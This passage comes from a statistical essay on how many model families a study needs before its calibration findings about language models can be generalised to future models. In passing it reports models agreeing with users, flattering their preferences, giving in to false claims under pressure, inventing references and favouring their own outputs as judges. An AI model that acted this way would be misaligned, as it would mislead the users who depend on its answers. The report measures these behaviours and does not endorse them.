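Shared mistakes are more direct evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, and that the overlap is substantially higher for models with the same developer or base architecture. The overlap is also higher for more accurate models. If that pattern continues as models improve, future families may be less independent than today's.

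Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the overlap. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and a judgement counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. In Kish's formula, with all nine models as a single cluster, this gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

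effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At this level of correlation, no number of similar models would count for more than about 2.6. Two further datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48. Many of the items are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, but the human annotators' own effective numbers were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8.

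Effective size depends on what one is estimating. Kohli's figure concerns votes on individual questions, so it does not show that seven families are worth two in a study of calibration. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measures the effective size of 32 models in three ways, using the same answers from three similar tasks. The models count as about two votes when the measure is right or wrong answers, 2.3 to 3.8 when it is how closely their combined answers match the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when it is the variety of their deviations from that spread.

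If models from many families fail on the same questions, a quirk of one benchmark can shift all their calibration scores in the same direction, and adding more families won't average it out.

Tieman and Markou asked which pairs of models share the most mistakes. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than separately, which reveals common structure in the text. They then subtracted what length and the mix of characters alone would explain. On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs whose answers differed more chose the same wrong option less often. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. With two stronger measures of meaning, it shrank to −0.13 and −0.11. The association is modest, and they suggest this is partly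 because the 20 providers' models differ so little. They suspect the models are similar because training data, architectures and methods have converged, and possibly because of distillation, but they did not test these causes.

They also ran PhyloLM on 30 of the models. Its distances had essentially no association with shared mistakes (0.02, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.07). This wasn't a fair test of ancestry, because they could reach the models only through chat services, where the first four characters are often the opening of a polite reply, a problem Yax and colleagues had warned about. Calibration studies therefore don't yet have a dependable family tree of current chat models to use in place of developers' names.

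A researcher can still check how much dependence between families would matter. If ρ_w is the correlation between two models in the same family and ρ_b the correlation between two models in different families, the effective sample size becomes

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ_w + (n − m)ρ_b)

For the 20 models in four families, with a within-family correlation (ρ_w) of 0.6, raising the between-family correlation (ρ_b) from 0 to 0.1 reduces the effective number of models from 5.9 to 4.1. Raising it to 0.2 reduces the effective number to 3.1.

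The loss of information matters when the model we want to predict is built differently from those surveyed. If all current developers use much the same web text and post-training methods, a new model built the same way will probably share their common traits, and a finding that holds in every family is a good guide to it. But α and β absorb whatever all the surveyed families share, so these traits add nothing to the measured between-family variance. Even if a survey of 20 developers found almost no such variance, it would be weak evidence about a company that trains mainly on synthetic text or replaces the transformer.

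## How many families a claim about future models needs

One family is enough to show that an effect exists. It is also enough for a claim about other sizes in that family, but the claim needs more sizes than most studies test. Suppose a developer measures ECE at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and fits a straight line. Two points determine a line, so three leave very little information about how far ECE scatters around it. The 95% prediction interval for a model with a trillion parameters then extends about 23 times the estimated scatter on either side of the line. With ten sizes spread over the same range, it extends 3.3 times the scatter. If the scatter is 0.01, the margins are ±0.23 and ±0.03, and both assume that the line stays straight.

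All the other claims concern families that nobody has tested. The simplest way to judge them is to count each family as one independent unit, however many models it contains. If families share training text or methods, the effective sample size is smaller, so more families are needed.

### Correlations across families

Some claims compare families with one another, for example that developers who use more training text per parameter get better-calibrated models. Each family then supplies one point. Fisher's transformation gives these 95% intervals for an observed correlation of 0.8:

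| Families | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

A correlation observed across four families is compatible with almost any true correlation, including a strong one in the opposite direction. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, a sample of four is equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1, so a correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction turns up by chance one time in five.

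The same transformation shows how many families a researcher should plan for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the usual 5% level, the number needed is

k = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

where z is the transformed true correlation. This gives about 14 families for a correlation of 0.7, 30 for 0.5 and 85 for 0.3.

Tao and colleagues surveyed 80 language models from ten developers. With ten families, a study has about a 13% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. An observed correlation has to reach 0.63 to count as significant, so a study that did detect the effect would report it as at least twice its real size.

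### The direction of an effect

If a share p of all families would show an effect in a given direction, the chance that k randomly chosen families all show it is p^k. The 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/k)

| Families tested, all in agreement | Lower bound on the share that would agree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

A result from one family rules out only the possibility that the effect is very rare. Claiming that "most" families show the effect takes at least five families without an exception, and claiming "at least nine in ten" takes 29. If one of ten families is an exception, the lower bound on the share of families that show the effect drops from 74% to 61%. A study with one exception needs 46 families to raise that bound to 90%.

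In the surveys, the largest model's stated confidence had a lower ECE than the smallest model's in three developers' families. Agreement across three families gives a lower bound of only 37%. The surveys also found that all 11 models tested on LifeEval, from five developers, were more overconfident on harder questions. Counting the models separately would give a bound of 76%, but counting developers gives 55%.

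Linguists have faced the same question, with far more languages to choose from than there are model families. Jäger writes that in 1963 Joseph Greenberg used a sample of 30 languages to propose 45 universal or nearly universal statements about language. Even if a pattern held in all 30, and the languages were independent, up to about one in ten of all languages could still be exceptions.

The formula also treats the direction in each family as known. If ECE really falls by 0.01 for every tenfold increase in model size, and the typical measurement error is 0.007, a study will get the direction wrong in about 8% of such families. Better measurement within each family does help here, because it removes false exceptions.

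### The size of the effect in the next family

Let s be the standard deviation of the slopes measured in k families. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the slope measured in one new family is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1/k under the root covers the uncertainty about the average, and the 1 covers the new family's own departure from that average. The interval for the average alone is mean ± t × s / √k, which has only the first of these parts.

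| Families | Margin for the average | Margin for the next family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undefined | Undefined |
| 2 | 9.0s | 15.6s |
| 3 | 2.5s | 5.0s |
| 5 | 1.2s | 3.0s |
| 10 | 0.7s | 2.4s |
| 30 | 0.4s | 2.1s |
| 100 | 0.2s | 2.0s |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.96s |

With one family, there is no spread to calculate and so no interval. Going from three families to ten halves the margin for the next family, but adding more after that narrows it only a little. More families improve the estimates of the average and the spread, but they don't make the families more alike. The margin for a new family can fall below 1.96s only if researchers find out why families differ and can tell which kind the new one is.

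The published figures for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 allow a rough calculation. Between the smallest and largest models compared in each family, the ECE of stated confidence fell by 0.252, 0.115 and 0.383 respectively for every tenfold increase in size. The average fall is 0.250, and the standard deviation, s, is 0.134. The prediction interval for a fourth family runs from a fall of 0.92 to a rise of 0.42, which excludes hardly anything because ECE can't exceed 1. Even the interval for the average includes zero, as it runs from a fall of 0.58 to a rise of 0.08. The three series cover different ranges of size, which probably adds to the spread, but three families would be too few even if the ranges matched.

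If the average and the spread stayed at these values, adding more families would never bring the whole prediction interval below zero, because 1.96 × 0.134 is 0.263, which is larger than the average drop. Still, with a normal distribution, only about 3% of families would show a rise. A forecaster could be fairly confident that a new family's larger models would be better calibrated, but would have little idea by how much.

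The number of families needed for the interval to exclude zero depends on the size of the average effect relative to the spread. If the average effect is three times the spread, six families are enough. At 2.5 times the spread, it takes nine families, and at 2.1 times, it takes 26. Below 1.96 times, the interval includes zero however many families are studied.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine trials of a treatment to predict what the next trial might find. Noma and Schwarzer (2026), in *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, give two examples with only six trials each. Intravenous iron for heart failure appeared beneficial on average, but every prediction interval they calculated included the possibility of no benefit. Warfarin-type drugs reduced strokes so much that every interval contained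 only beneficial effects.

### When measurement error hides the spread

The spread s mixes real differences between families with measurement error in each family's slope. To predict the new family's true slope, researchers have to separate them. The usual method estimates the between-family variance τ² and then calculates

mean ± t × √(SE² + τ²)

where SE is the standard error of the average and t has k − 2 degrees of freedom. This treats the estimate of τ² as if it were the true value, and with few families it can be badly wrong.

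Suppose real differences between families and measurement error each account for half the variance in the measured slopes. Subtracting the known error variance from the observed variance will then give zero or less in about 26% of studies with five families and about 12% of studies with ten. In those studies, software reports that the families don't differ at all, and the researcher gets an interval that is too narrow, with no warning.

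An estimate of how much models differ can be very imprecise when it is based on only three models. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a simulated example in which three language models graded 120 pieces of writing on a scale from 0 to 5. The estimated variance in severity between models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. As a standard deviation, the interval runs from 0.14 points, which hardly matters, to 2.0 points, which would make the grades useless.

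Noma and Schwarzer address this by letting τ² vary. Their method first draws a plausible value of τ², then a plausible average given that value, and then a new effect given both. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the new effects form the interval. They tested the method on simulated collections of 4 to 20 studies, with 5,000 repetitions for each setting. The conventional intervals contained the new effect substantially less than 95% of the time, especially with five studies. The new intervals mostly contained it 95% of the time or slightly more, but they were somewhat wider.

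Kronthaler and Held (2025), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, likewise found that 95% prediction intervals typically achieve their stated coverage with more than three studies, if they account for uncertainty about the spread between studies. Four or five families are therefore enough for an interval with accurate coverage, though it may be too wide to be useful.

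### Starting from one family

A Bayesian can reply that one family isn't useless, because nobody starts from complete ignorance. Suppose that calibration improves with size in the one tested family, with a slope of 1 in some convenient unit and negligible measurement error. Suppose also that earlier research has established the between-family standard deviation τ, and that nothing is known in advance about the average slope. The tested family differs from the average with variance τ², and the next family differs from it with the same variance. The next slope therefore has a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 2τ², and the probability that it is positive is

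Φ(1 / (τ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Known between-family spread τ | Probability that the next slope is positive |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 64% |

All three probabilities come from the same observation, so they differ only because the assumed spread differs. The first would justify a good deal of confidence, but as the spread grows, the probability approaches 50%, however precisely the developer has measured its own models.

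Data from one family can't correct the assumption either. A researcher who gives the three values of τ equal probability gets an average answer of 77%. The three values remain equally probable after the researcher sees the slope of 1, because a single slope fits each of them equally well when the average slope could be anything. Testing more sizes in the same family leaves the answer at 77%. The researcher needs at least one more family before the data can start to favour one value of τ over another.

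Prior beliefs about the average slope also matter. Someone who doubts that size generally affects calibration might expect the average slope to be around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If τ is also 1, the probability of a positive slope in the next family falls from 76% to 66%.

The statistician Andrew Gelman defends this use of earlier knowledge in *Fitting multilevel models when the number of groups is small* (2019). He argues that the prior distribution (what the researcher assumes before seeing the data) matters more when there is little data, and that flat priors make no sense because they allow effects of unrealistic size. A reader, Matthew Poes, describes a small pilot of a training programme that found an effect of about 0.8, when similar programmes usually achieved 0.2 to 0.5 at best. Poes expected the second study to find a smaller effect, and a prior based on the earlier programmes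 would also have lowered the estimate.

Priors designed to assume nothing don't solve the problem. The 2019 study *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* tested 11 of them in simulations and found that the choice of prior strongly affected how often the intervals contained the new effect. When a meta-analysis included fewer than ten studies, none of the 11 gave accurate intervals.

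For calibration, a reasonable prior for τ could come from related effects in many families, such as how much the effect of size on accuracy differs between developers. It would have to come from families other than the one under study. If a developer reports a 92% chance for rival models based on its own data, its information about rivals came from another source, which readers need to know.

### Rules of thumb for few groups

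Researchers in other fields have long asked how many groups, such as countries, schools or mountains, a study needs. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, list minimums of five to eight groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology, and consider the threshold arbitrary.

Recommendations for the minimum number of groups differ partly because they are for estimating different things. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having fewer than five groups makes the variance between groups hard to estimate, but does not strongly affect estimates of the average effect. Maas and Hox's well-known advice, from their 2004 simulations of linear models, was ten groups for average effects, 30 for variances and 50 for accurate standard errors. A claim about the next model family depends on the variance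 between families, so the higher minimums apply.

Bryan and Jenkins, in *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, simulated surveys of 1,000 people in each of 5 to 100 countries. For numerical outcomes, such as hours worked, the analysis understated the variation between countries by 8% with five countries and by about 1% or less with 20. For yes-or-no outcomes, it understated the variation by more than 30% with five countries, and the error fell below 5% only with about 30 or more. They suggest at least 25 countries for numerical outcomes and 30 for yes-or-no ones, but warn that no single minimum suits every study. A study that models each answer as right or wrong has a yes-or-no outcome. One that first calculates a slope for each family has a numerical outcome, so it probably needs somewhat fewer families.

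Economists have reached much the same view. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) puts the minimum at perhaps 20 groups if all are the same size, and more if they are not. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) reject the popular thresholds of 42 and 50 groups. They write that inference can be fairly reliable with 20 groups in favourable cases, while even 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones.

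The unfavourable cases mostly arise when a few groups contain most of the data. Roughly half of US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so a study of state company law may have half its data in one state. In simulations with half the data in one group, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them almost 50% of the time, even with 201 groups. Surveys of language models can be nearly as lopsided. The 80-model survey covers ten developers, but so many of its models are Qwen models that counting developers would make a pooled analysis look safer than it is.

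### Methods that work with few families

A simple way to keep one family from dominating is to calculate a slope for each family and treat the slopes as the data. MacKinnon and colleagues describe this approach, which Ibragimov and Müller proposed in 2010. The test compares the average slope divided by its standard error with a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of families. A family with 29 models counts no more than a family with three, although its slope may be more precise.

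Repeating the analysis with each family left out in turn also helps, because it shows how much the size of the effect depends on which developers' models are included. The average fall in ECE is 0.250 for the three slopes from Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, but it drops to 0.184 without Gemma and rises to 0.317 without Llama.

Researchers who prefer to fit one statistical model to all the data can use a mixed-effects model. *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters* reports that these models remain accurate with few groups if the researcher uses a t-distribution with suitable degrees of freedom and estimates the variances by restricted maximum likelihood, which allows for the uncertainty in the average effects. The model must also account for differences in the effect between groups. Oberpriller and colleagues simulated the effect of temperature on plant height on two to eight mountains. When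 the effect differed between mountains, letting both the slope and the average height vary avoided overconfident results. A calibration study that gives each family its own intercept but assumes a common slope leaves out the variation in slope that matters for the next family.

Another option is a randomisation test, which needs weaker assumptions about how results within a family depend on each other. If size had no effect on average, and slopes were equally likely to be positive or negative, reversing the sign of any family's slope would give an equally likely set of results. The researcher tries all 2^k combinations of signs for k families, and the p-value is the share that give an average slope at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five families, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, which occurs when all five slopes have the same sign. A p-value below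 0.05 requires at least six families.

A slope can't be estimated from a single model size, so a developer that has released only one can't be included on its own. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) merges groups until each yields an estimate, and notes that researchers must then choose how to merge them. Merging model families is risky because if one company has released a small model and another a large one, the slope between the two reflects differences in recipe as well as size.

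Sometimes only one family has the feature of interest, such as a new post-training method. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) shows that a comparison is still possible if the researcher assumes a limit on how much more variable the unusual group may be than the others. The same method can be used to calculate how much more variable that group would have to be for chance to explain the result. Suppose that ten ordinary families have slopes with a standard deviation of s, and that the slope in the unusual family differs from their average by 4s. In the simplest version, with normally distributed slopes, chance remains a plausible explanation only if families of the unusual kind vary at least 1.74 times as much as the ordinary ones. The researcher has to judge whether they do, because one family can't show how much its kind varies.

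A researcher with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more families. With the earlier invented values, a between-family standard deviation of 0.02 and measurement noise of 0.01, twelve models ranging from 1 to 100 billion parameters give these typical errors in the overall slope:

| Twelve models | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One family, twelve sizes | 0.021 |
| Three families, four sizes each | 0.012 |
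| Six families, two sizes each | 0.009 |

Two model sizes can't show whether the trend is curved, so three or four are often a sensible compromise. Kishore's simulated grading study had a similar result. With four grades for each piece of writing, reliability was 0.88 with two models and two prompts each, and 0.84 with one model and four prompts.

Kishore also shows that reliability is higher when the claim is narrower. With three models and four prompts, it was 0.93 when the three models were treated as a sample of language models in general, and 0.98 when the claim was only about those three. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports 0.98 and then discusses language models in general is using the wrong figure.

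### Estimating the number from a pilot study

Some calibration findings are rankings rather than slopes. For example, researchers might rank four ways of measuring confidence by their ECE in each family, then check whether the same one always comes first. Matteucci and Neumann (2026) offer a method for such results in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*. It starts with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two results are. One kernel compares only the position of a chosen item in each ranking, another only which items come first, and a third the whole order.

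The method then measures the distance between two sets of results, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

A study of size n counts as externally valid if the MMD between two independent studies of that size would be below a tolerance ε with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Matteucci and Neumann prove that for large studies, the 95th percentile of the MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The number of cases needed is therefore proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance requires four times as many.

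A researcher can therefore start with, say, ten cases, resample them to see how the MMD shrinks, estimate how many cases are needed, and add ten more if the estimate exceeds the number already tested. Matteucci and Neumann tried this on an existing comparison of 32 ways of preparing data for machine learning. The procedure stopped after 20 datasets with an estimate of 13, and estimates from 30 and 40 datasets were both 12.

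Their examples sample datasets and tasks. One includes 55 language models, but these are the items being ranked, so the result shows how many tasks a comparison needs, not how many families. One could sample families instead, but a pilot of ten families would already be as large as most calibration surveys. In the one artificial case where they could check the estimates, pilots of ten came within 0.1 of the desired probability.

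High agreement can also be uninformative. On some tasks, most of the language models failed nearly everything, so the rankings were all ties and looked perfectly stable.

The method has a more basic limit for forecasting because it compares whole studies. If calibration improved with size in half of all families and worsened in the other half, two large surveys would both find an even split and agree almost perfectly, but calibration in the next family would still be equally likely to improve or worsen with size.

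### Future families as a random draw

All of these numbers assume that future families resemble a random draw from the same population as past ones. A slightly weaker assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that a researcher who hasn't seen the results has no reason to expect anything different from the new family than from any of the old ones. Bryan and Jenkins call it a strong assumption even for countries, which researchers can list, whereas nobody can randomly sample models that developers haven't built yet.

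The families in a survey aren't a random sample of current families either, since researchers often choose ones with several sizes and available token probabilities. The prediction interval applies to new families of that kind, and may not hold for a company's single large model if the company withholds its token probabilities.

A more serious problem is that the whole distribution of slopes can move over time if developers change how they train models. Suppose researchers have tested so many families that they know the old average and spread τ exactly, and their 95% interval extends 1.96τ on either side of that average. If the average for new families then moves by τ, the interval will contain only 83% of them, and if the average moves by 2τ, the interval will contain 48%. Testing more of the old families would not have helped, since the interval was already correct for them.

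The assumption can also fail in the forecaster's favour. The next generation of a release line may resemble its predecessor more closely than a randomly chosen family would, so an interval based on the spread between developers would be too wide. A researcher could estimate the resemblance from past generations, but that means assuming that the next step in the line will be like the earlier ones.

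Adding release dates to the analysis can reveal a steady drift among past families, but not a change that hasn't happened yet, such as the first use of a new training method. Measuring how often such changes have overturned earlier findings requires results from later models, since it can't be calculated from the original sample.

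## Tests on left-out models and on later releases

Researchers have two direct ways to test whether a finding carries over to new models, and it can pass either test and fail the other. They can fit the trend to the models from every developer but one, then measure how well it predicts that developer's models. They can also publish a forecast and check it when the next model comes out.

### Leaving out one family

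In a leave-one-family-out test, the researcher removes one family, predicts its result from the others, and repeats this for every family in turn. The slopes for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 give a small example. Each prediction is the average of the other two families' falls in ECE for every tenfold increase in size:

| Family left out | Predicted fall | Measured fall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
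| Qwen3 | 0.249 | 0.252 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.317 | 0.115 | 0.202 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.199 |

All three predictions are in the right direction. Their root-mean-square error is 0.164, compared with 0.273 for predicting that size has no effect. For Llama 3.1, though, predicting no effect would have been closer. Comparing predictions with a naive forecast is always worthwhile, because a prediction that can't beat "no effect" or "same as last time" gives little reason to think that the finding carries over.

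To test whether a finding holds for a new model family, the researcher has to leave out every model in one family. If the researcher removes a single model and keeps its relatives, the test only shows whether the finding holds at another size in a known family. This mistake is easy to make in the 80-model survey, where removing one Qwen model leaves dozens of its relatives in the data. A model distilled from one family into another, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, should be left out whenever either parent family is.

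Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested both kinds of left-out model. They trained a separate language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether other models' answers were right. The training data were graded answers to MMLU questions from eight models (five Qwen, two Llama and one Gemma). They gave this predictor the question, the answering model's name and its full answer, and took the probability the predictor assigned to "yes" as its confidence that the answer was right.

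Two further models were not in the training data. Phi-3-mini, from Microsoft, belongs to a family that the predictor had never seen, while Qwen3-32B is a larger relative of a model in the training set. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues also trained a predictor on each of these models' own graded answers, and asked the models themselves, using P(True). All the figures are for new questions:

| Source of the confidence | Phi-3-mini: ECE | Phi-3-mini: AUROC | Qwen3-32B: ECE | Qwen3-32B: AUROC |
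|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.042 | 0.643 | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Predictor trained on its own answers | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| Predictor trained on eight other models | 0.017 | 0.876 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The general predictor did as well on the family left out of its training data as on the one included, and slightly better than the predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself. It was trained on about eight times as many graded answers, which may account for the advantage. The test also covered only one left-out family, which is a very small sample. Phi-3-mini dates from 2024, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models in the training data date from 2025, so the test did not cover a later family.

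These results show that the predictor's ability to recognise wrong answers carried over to other models, but not that calibration itself does. The low ECEs belong to the predictor, and the calibration of the models' own confidence varied much more. Measured by P(True), ECE was 0.042 for Phi-3-mini, 0.074 for Qwen3-32B and 0.200 for Llama 3 70B. There are two fairly ordinary reasons why the predictor's ability would carry over. It knows many of the right answers itself, and different models tend to find the same questions hard. When Xiao and colleagues gave a predictor only the question, training on eight models still made it about two percentage points more accurate than training on one. Shared mistakes make this kind of prediction easier, but they also make a survey of many families less informative.

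Calibration transferred less well to new questions than to new models. A predictor trained on MMLU had an ECE of 0.105 on trivia questions, compared with 0.023 for one trained on trivia. The MMLU predictor still ranked the answers just as well (an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895), and recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering. On questions like those in the training data, their confidence followed their real accuracy. On other subjects, it followed how concentrated each model's answers were, so a model that reliably gave the same wrong answer would still have high confidence. A leave-one-family-out test on a single benchmark would miss this failure, because every family answers the same questions.

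### Forecasting the next release

Leaving out a family also can't reveal a change that affects every developer at about the same time. Suppose that the models of four developers are overconfident by 17, 18, 20 and 21 percentage points on some test. Predicting each from the average of the other three gives errors of less than three points, so the method looks accurate. The next year, all four developers start to penalise confident mistakes in training, and their new models are overconfident by only 3 to 6 points. A forecast of 19 points, the old average, is at least 13 points too high for each of them. Something similar happened with image classifiers. The designs that didn't fit the 2017 pattern did not exist in 2017, so they could not have been left out.

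A forecast published in advance would catch such a change. It also keeps researchers from adjusting their analysis to fit the models they test it on, because those models don't exist yet. In a test on left-out families, a researcher who tries six measures of confidence and reports the one that behaved most consistently across families has already used the "left-out" families to choose it.

A next-release test produces evidence slowly, with only one result per release, and from one developer at a time. Suppose a researcher publishes 95% prediction intervals and wants to show, at the 5% significance level, that they contain at least 80% of new releases. That takes 14 successes in a row, since intervals with 80% coverage would succeed 13 times in a row about 5.5% of the time.

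In a backdated forecast, the researcher fits the trend to models released before some date, then predicts all the later ones, from every developer. This can detect a change shared across developers and produces many results at once. But the researcher may already know how the later models turned out, and those models may have been trained on old test questions. Leaked questions are a particular problem for calibration because they raise accuracy, which changes the ECE.

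Michael and colleagues measured the calibration of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, which provides one test, in hindsight, of whether a model's calibration predicts its successor's. Predicting no change in calibration would have been nearly right on LifeEval but badly wrong on HaluEval.

### Stable levels and stable trends

A prediction about the next model can be based on the current level of calibration or on the trend across releases. If three successive releases are overconfident by 24, 16 and 8 points, the prediction for the fourth would be 8 points if the level holds and zero if the trend continues. A measurement of 1 point would refute the level-based prediction and support the trend-based one.

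*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well score levels hold up across three successive generations of four open chat model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and they were tested on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. One benchmark tests truthfulness, two test social bias, one tests recognition of toxic text, and one tests whether a model can tell which requests to refuse, but none measures calibration. Four of the five are altered versions of standard benchmarks, so the scores can only be compared with others from this study.

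On average, a score changed by 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. Chance variation alone would produce an average change of about 2.2 points in a sample of that size. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse. The average was still 7.7 points for the steps where model size stayed the same, so the result does not depend on models getting bigger. It does depend somewhat on the developer. Leaving out Qwen, the most changeable line, lowers the average to 6.9 points, and leaving out Mistral, the steadiest, raises it to 9.4.

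It would be natural to conclude that one should follow the trend in each line instead of assuming that scores stay put. The published scores allow a check. There are 20 combinations of release line and benchmark, each with three scores, so one can use the first two to forecast the third:

| Forecast for the third generation | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same score as the second generation | 8.6 |
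| Same change as between the first two | 11.5 |

Neither the level nor the trend of scores was stable in these release lines, and following the trend gave worse predictions. The second change went in the same direction as the first in only nine of the 20 cases, about what coin flips would give. On the truthfulness test, Qwen's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, so a forecaster who followed the trend would have predicted 60.1% next, but the score fell to 24.7%. A trend drawn through two scores also includes the chance error in both, so it is a poor guide even when nothing has changed.

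*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports the opposite case, also using behavioural tests that don't measure calibration. In one test, Parikh gave 45 models 20 decisions with two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each model answered yes or no to a neutral question and to a version that invited agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). The effect of adding "right?" is the change in how often the model said yes.

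Across the 45 models, this effect ranged from +32 to −32 percentage points. Within every release line, it started out positive in the early generations and became negative in later ones:

| Release line | Early generations | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4 | −28 |
| Claude | +7 | −32 |
| Qwen | +16 | −11 |

Early models agreed more when a user asked for agreement, and a paper written then could have correctly reported this about language models in general. The newest models in every line do not behave this way. Leaving out one family at a time would not have exposed the problem, because early models from different developers behaved alike. However, two models that came out while Parikh was running the study both fell on the trend fitted without them.

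Two successes are encouraging but weak evidence, since a forecast with an even chance of looking right by luck would succeed twice in a row one time in four. The evidence is weaker still if the competing forecasts were close together. If the trend line moves by only a few points per generation, a new model's score can be close to both the trend and its predecessor's score, and so can't show which predicts better.

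Trends that have held so far may not continue. In another of Parikh's tests, 27 of 44 models asked to pick a word answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. Later releases in the Claude, GPT, Qwen and Grok lines gave more conventional answers than earlier ones, until the latest flagship models partly reversed the trend. Results can also depend on a question's wording. When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average, so the finding about "right?" doesn't extend even to a very similar question.

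Parikh also put models under social pressure, for instance by having a user insist that 5 × 9 = 54. The oldest third of 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. How the models resisted depended more on their developer. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings and offer an alternative, while Google's cited their own rules or nature. Forecasts of whether a model gives in should therefore be based on its generation and tested on the next release, while forecasts of how it refuses should be based on its developer and tested by leaving one family out. It's hard to know in advance whether a calibration finding will depend more on generation or on developer.

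A forecast about calibration should name the quantity that is expected to stay the same, because the level of overconfidence can change between generations while the trend with model size does not. Suppose a developer's models are overconfident by 20 points on average, and the larger ones are less overconfident than the smaller ones. If every model in the next generation is 8 points less overconfident than the previous model of the same size, the 20-point figure will no longer be correct, but the difference between large and small models will be unchanged.

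### How long well-known findings last

A single forecast shows whether one finding held, but estimating how often findings hold in general requires rerunning many of them. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

For each finding, they divided the effect in the newer models by the effect in the original paper. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as before, and 0 means it has disappeared. They then fitted a trend line to these values by release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake.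 The threshold for that finding is therefore 11%, and recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

Most of the expired findings were mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, or abandoning a correct answer when challenged. The weakened findings include social biases and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The three findings that grew stronger were that models prefer their own output when used as judges, adjust their praise to the user's preferences, and pick "random" numbers unevenly.

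Queen and Zou describe the expired, weakened and strengthened groups without naming any finding about whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The closest finding is about models abandoning correct answers when challenged, but a model can do that however well or poorly calibrated it is. The 44% therefore does not measure how often calibration findings expire.

If the 50 findings were a random sample of all findings about language models, the 95% interval for the share that had expired would run from 31% to 58%. But they were selected for being widely cited, which probably makes that share an unreliable base rate for a new claim. Developers may fix a famous failure sooner because of the attention it gets. Striking results also attract citations, and some are striking partly by luck, in which case a repeat will find a smaller effect even on the same model. Less prominent findings,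 including most of those about calibration, may fade more slowly.

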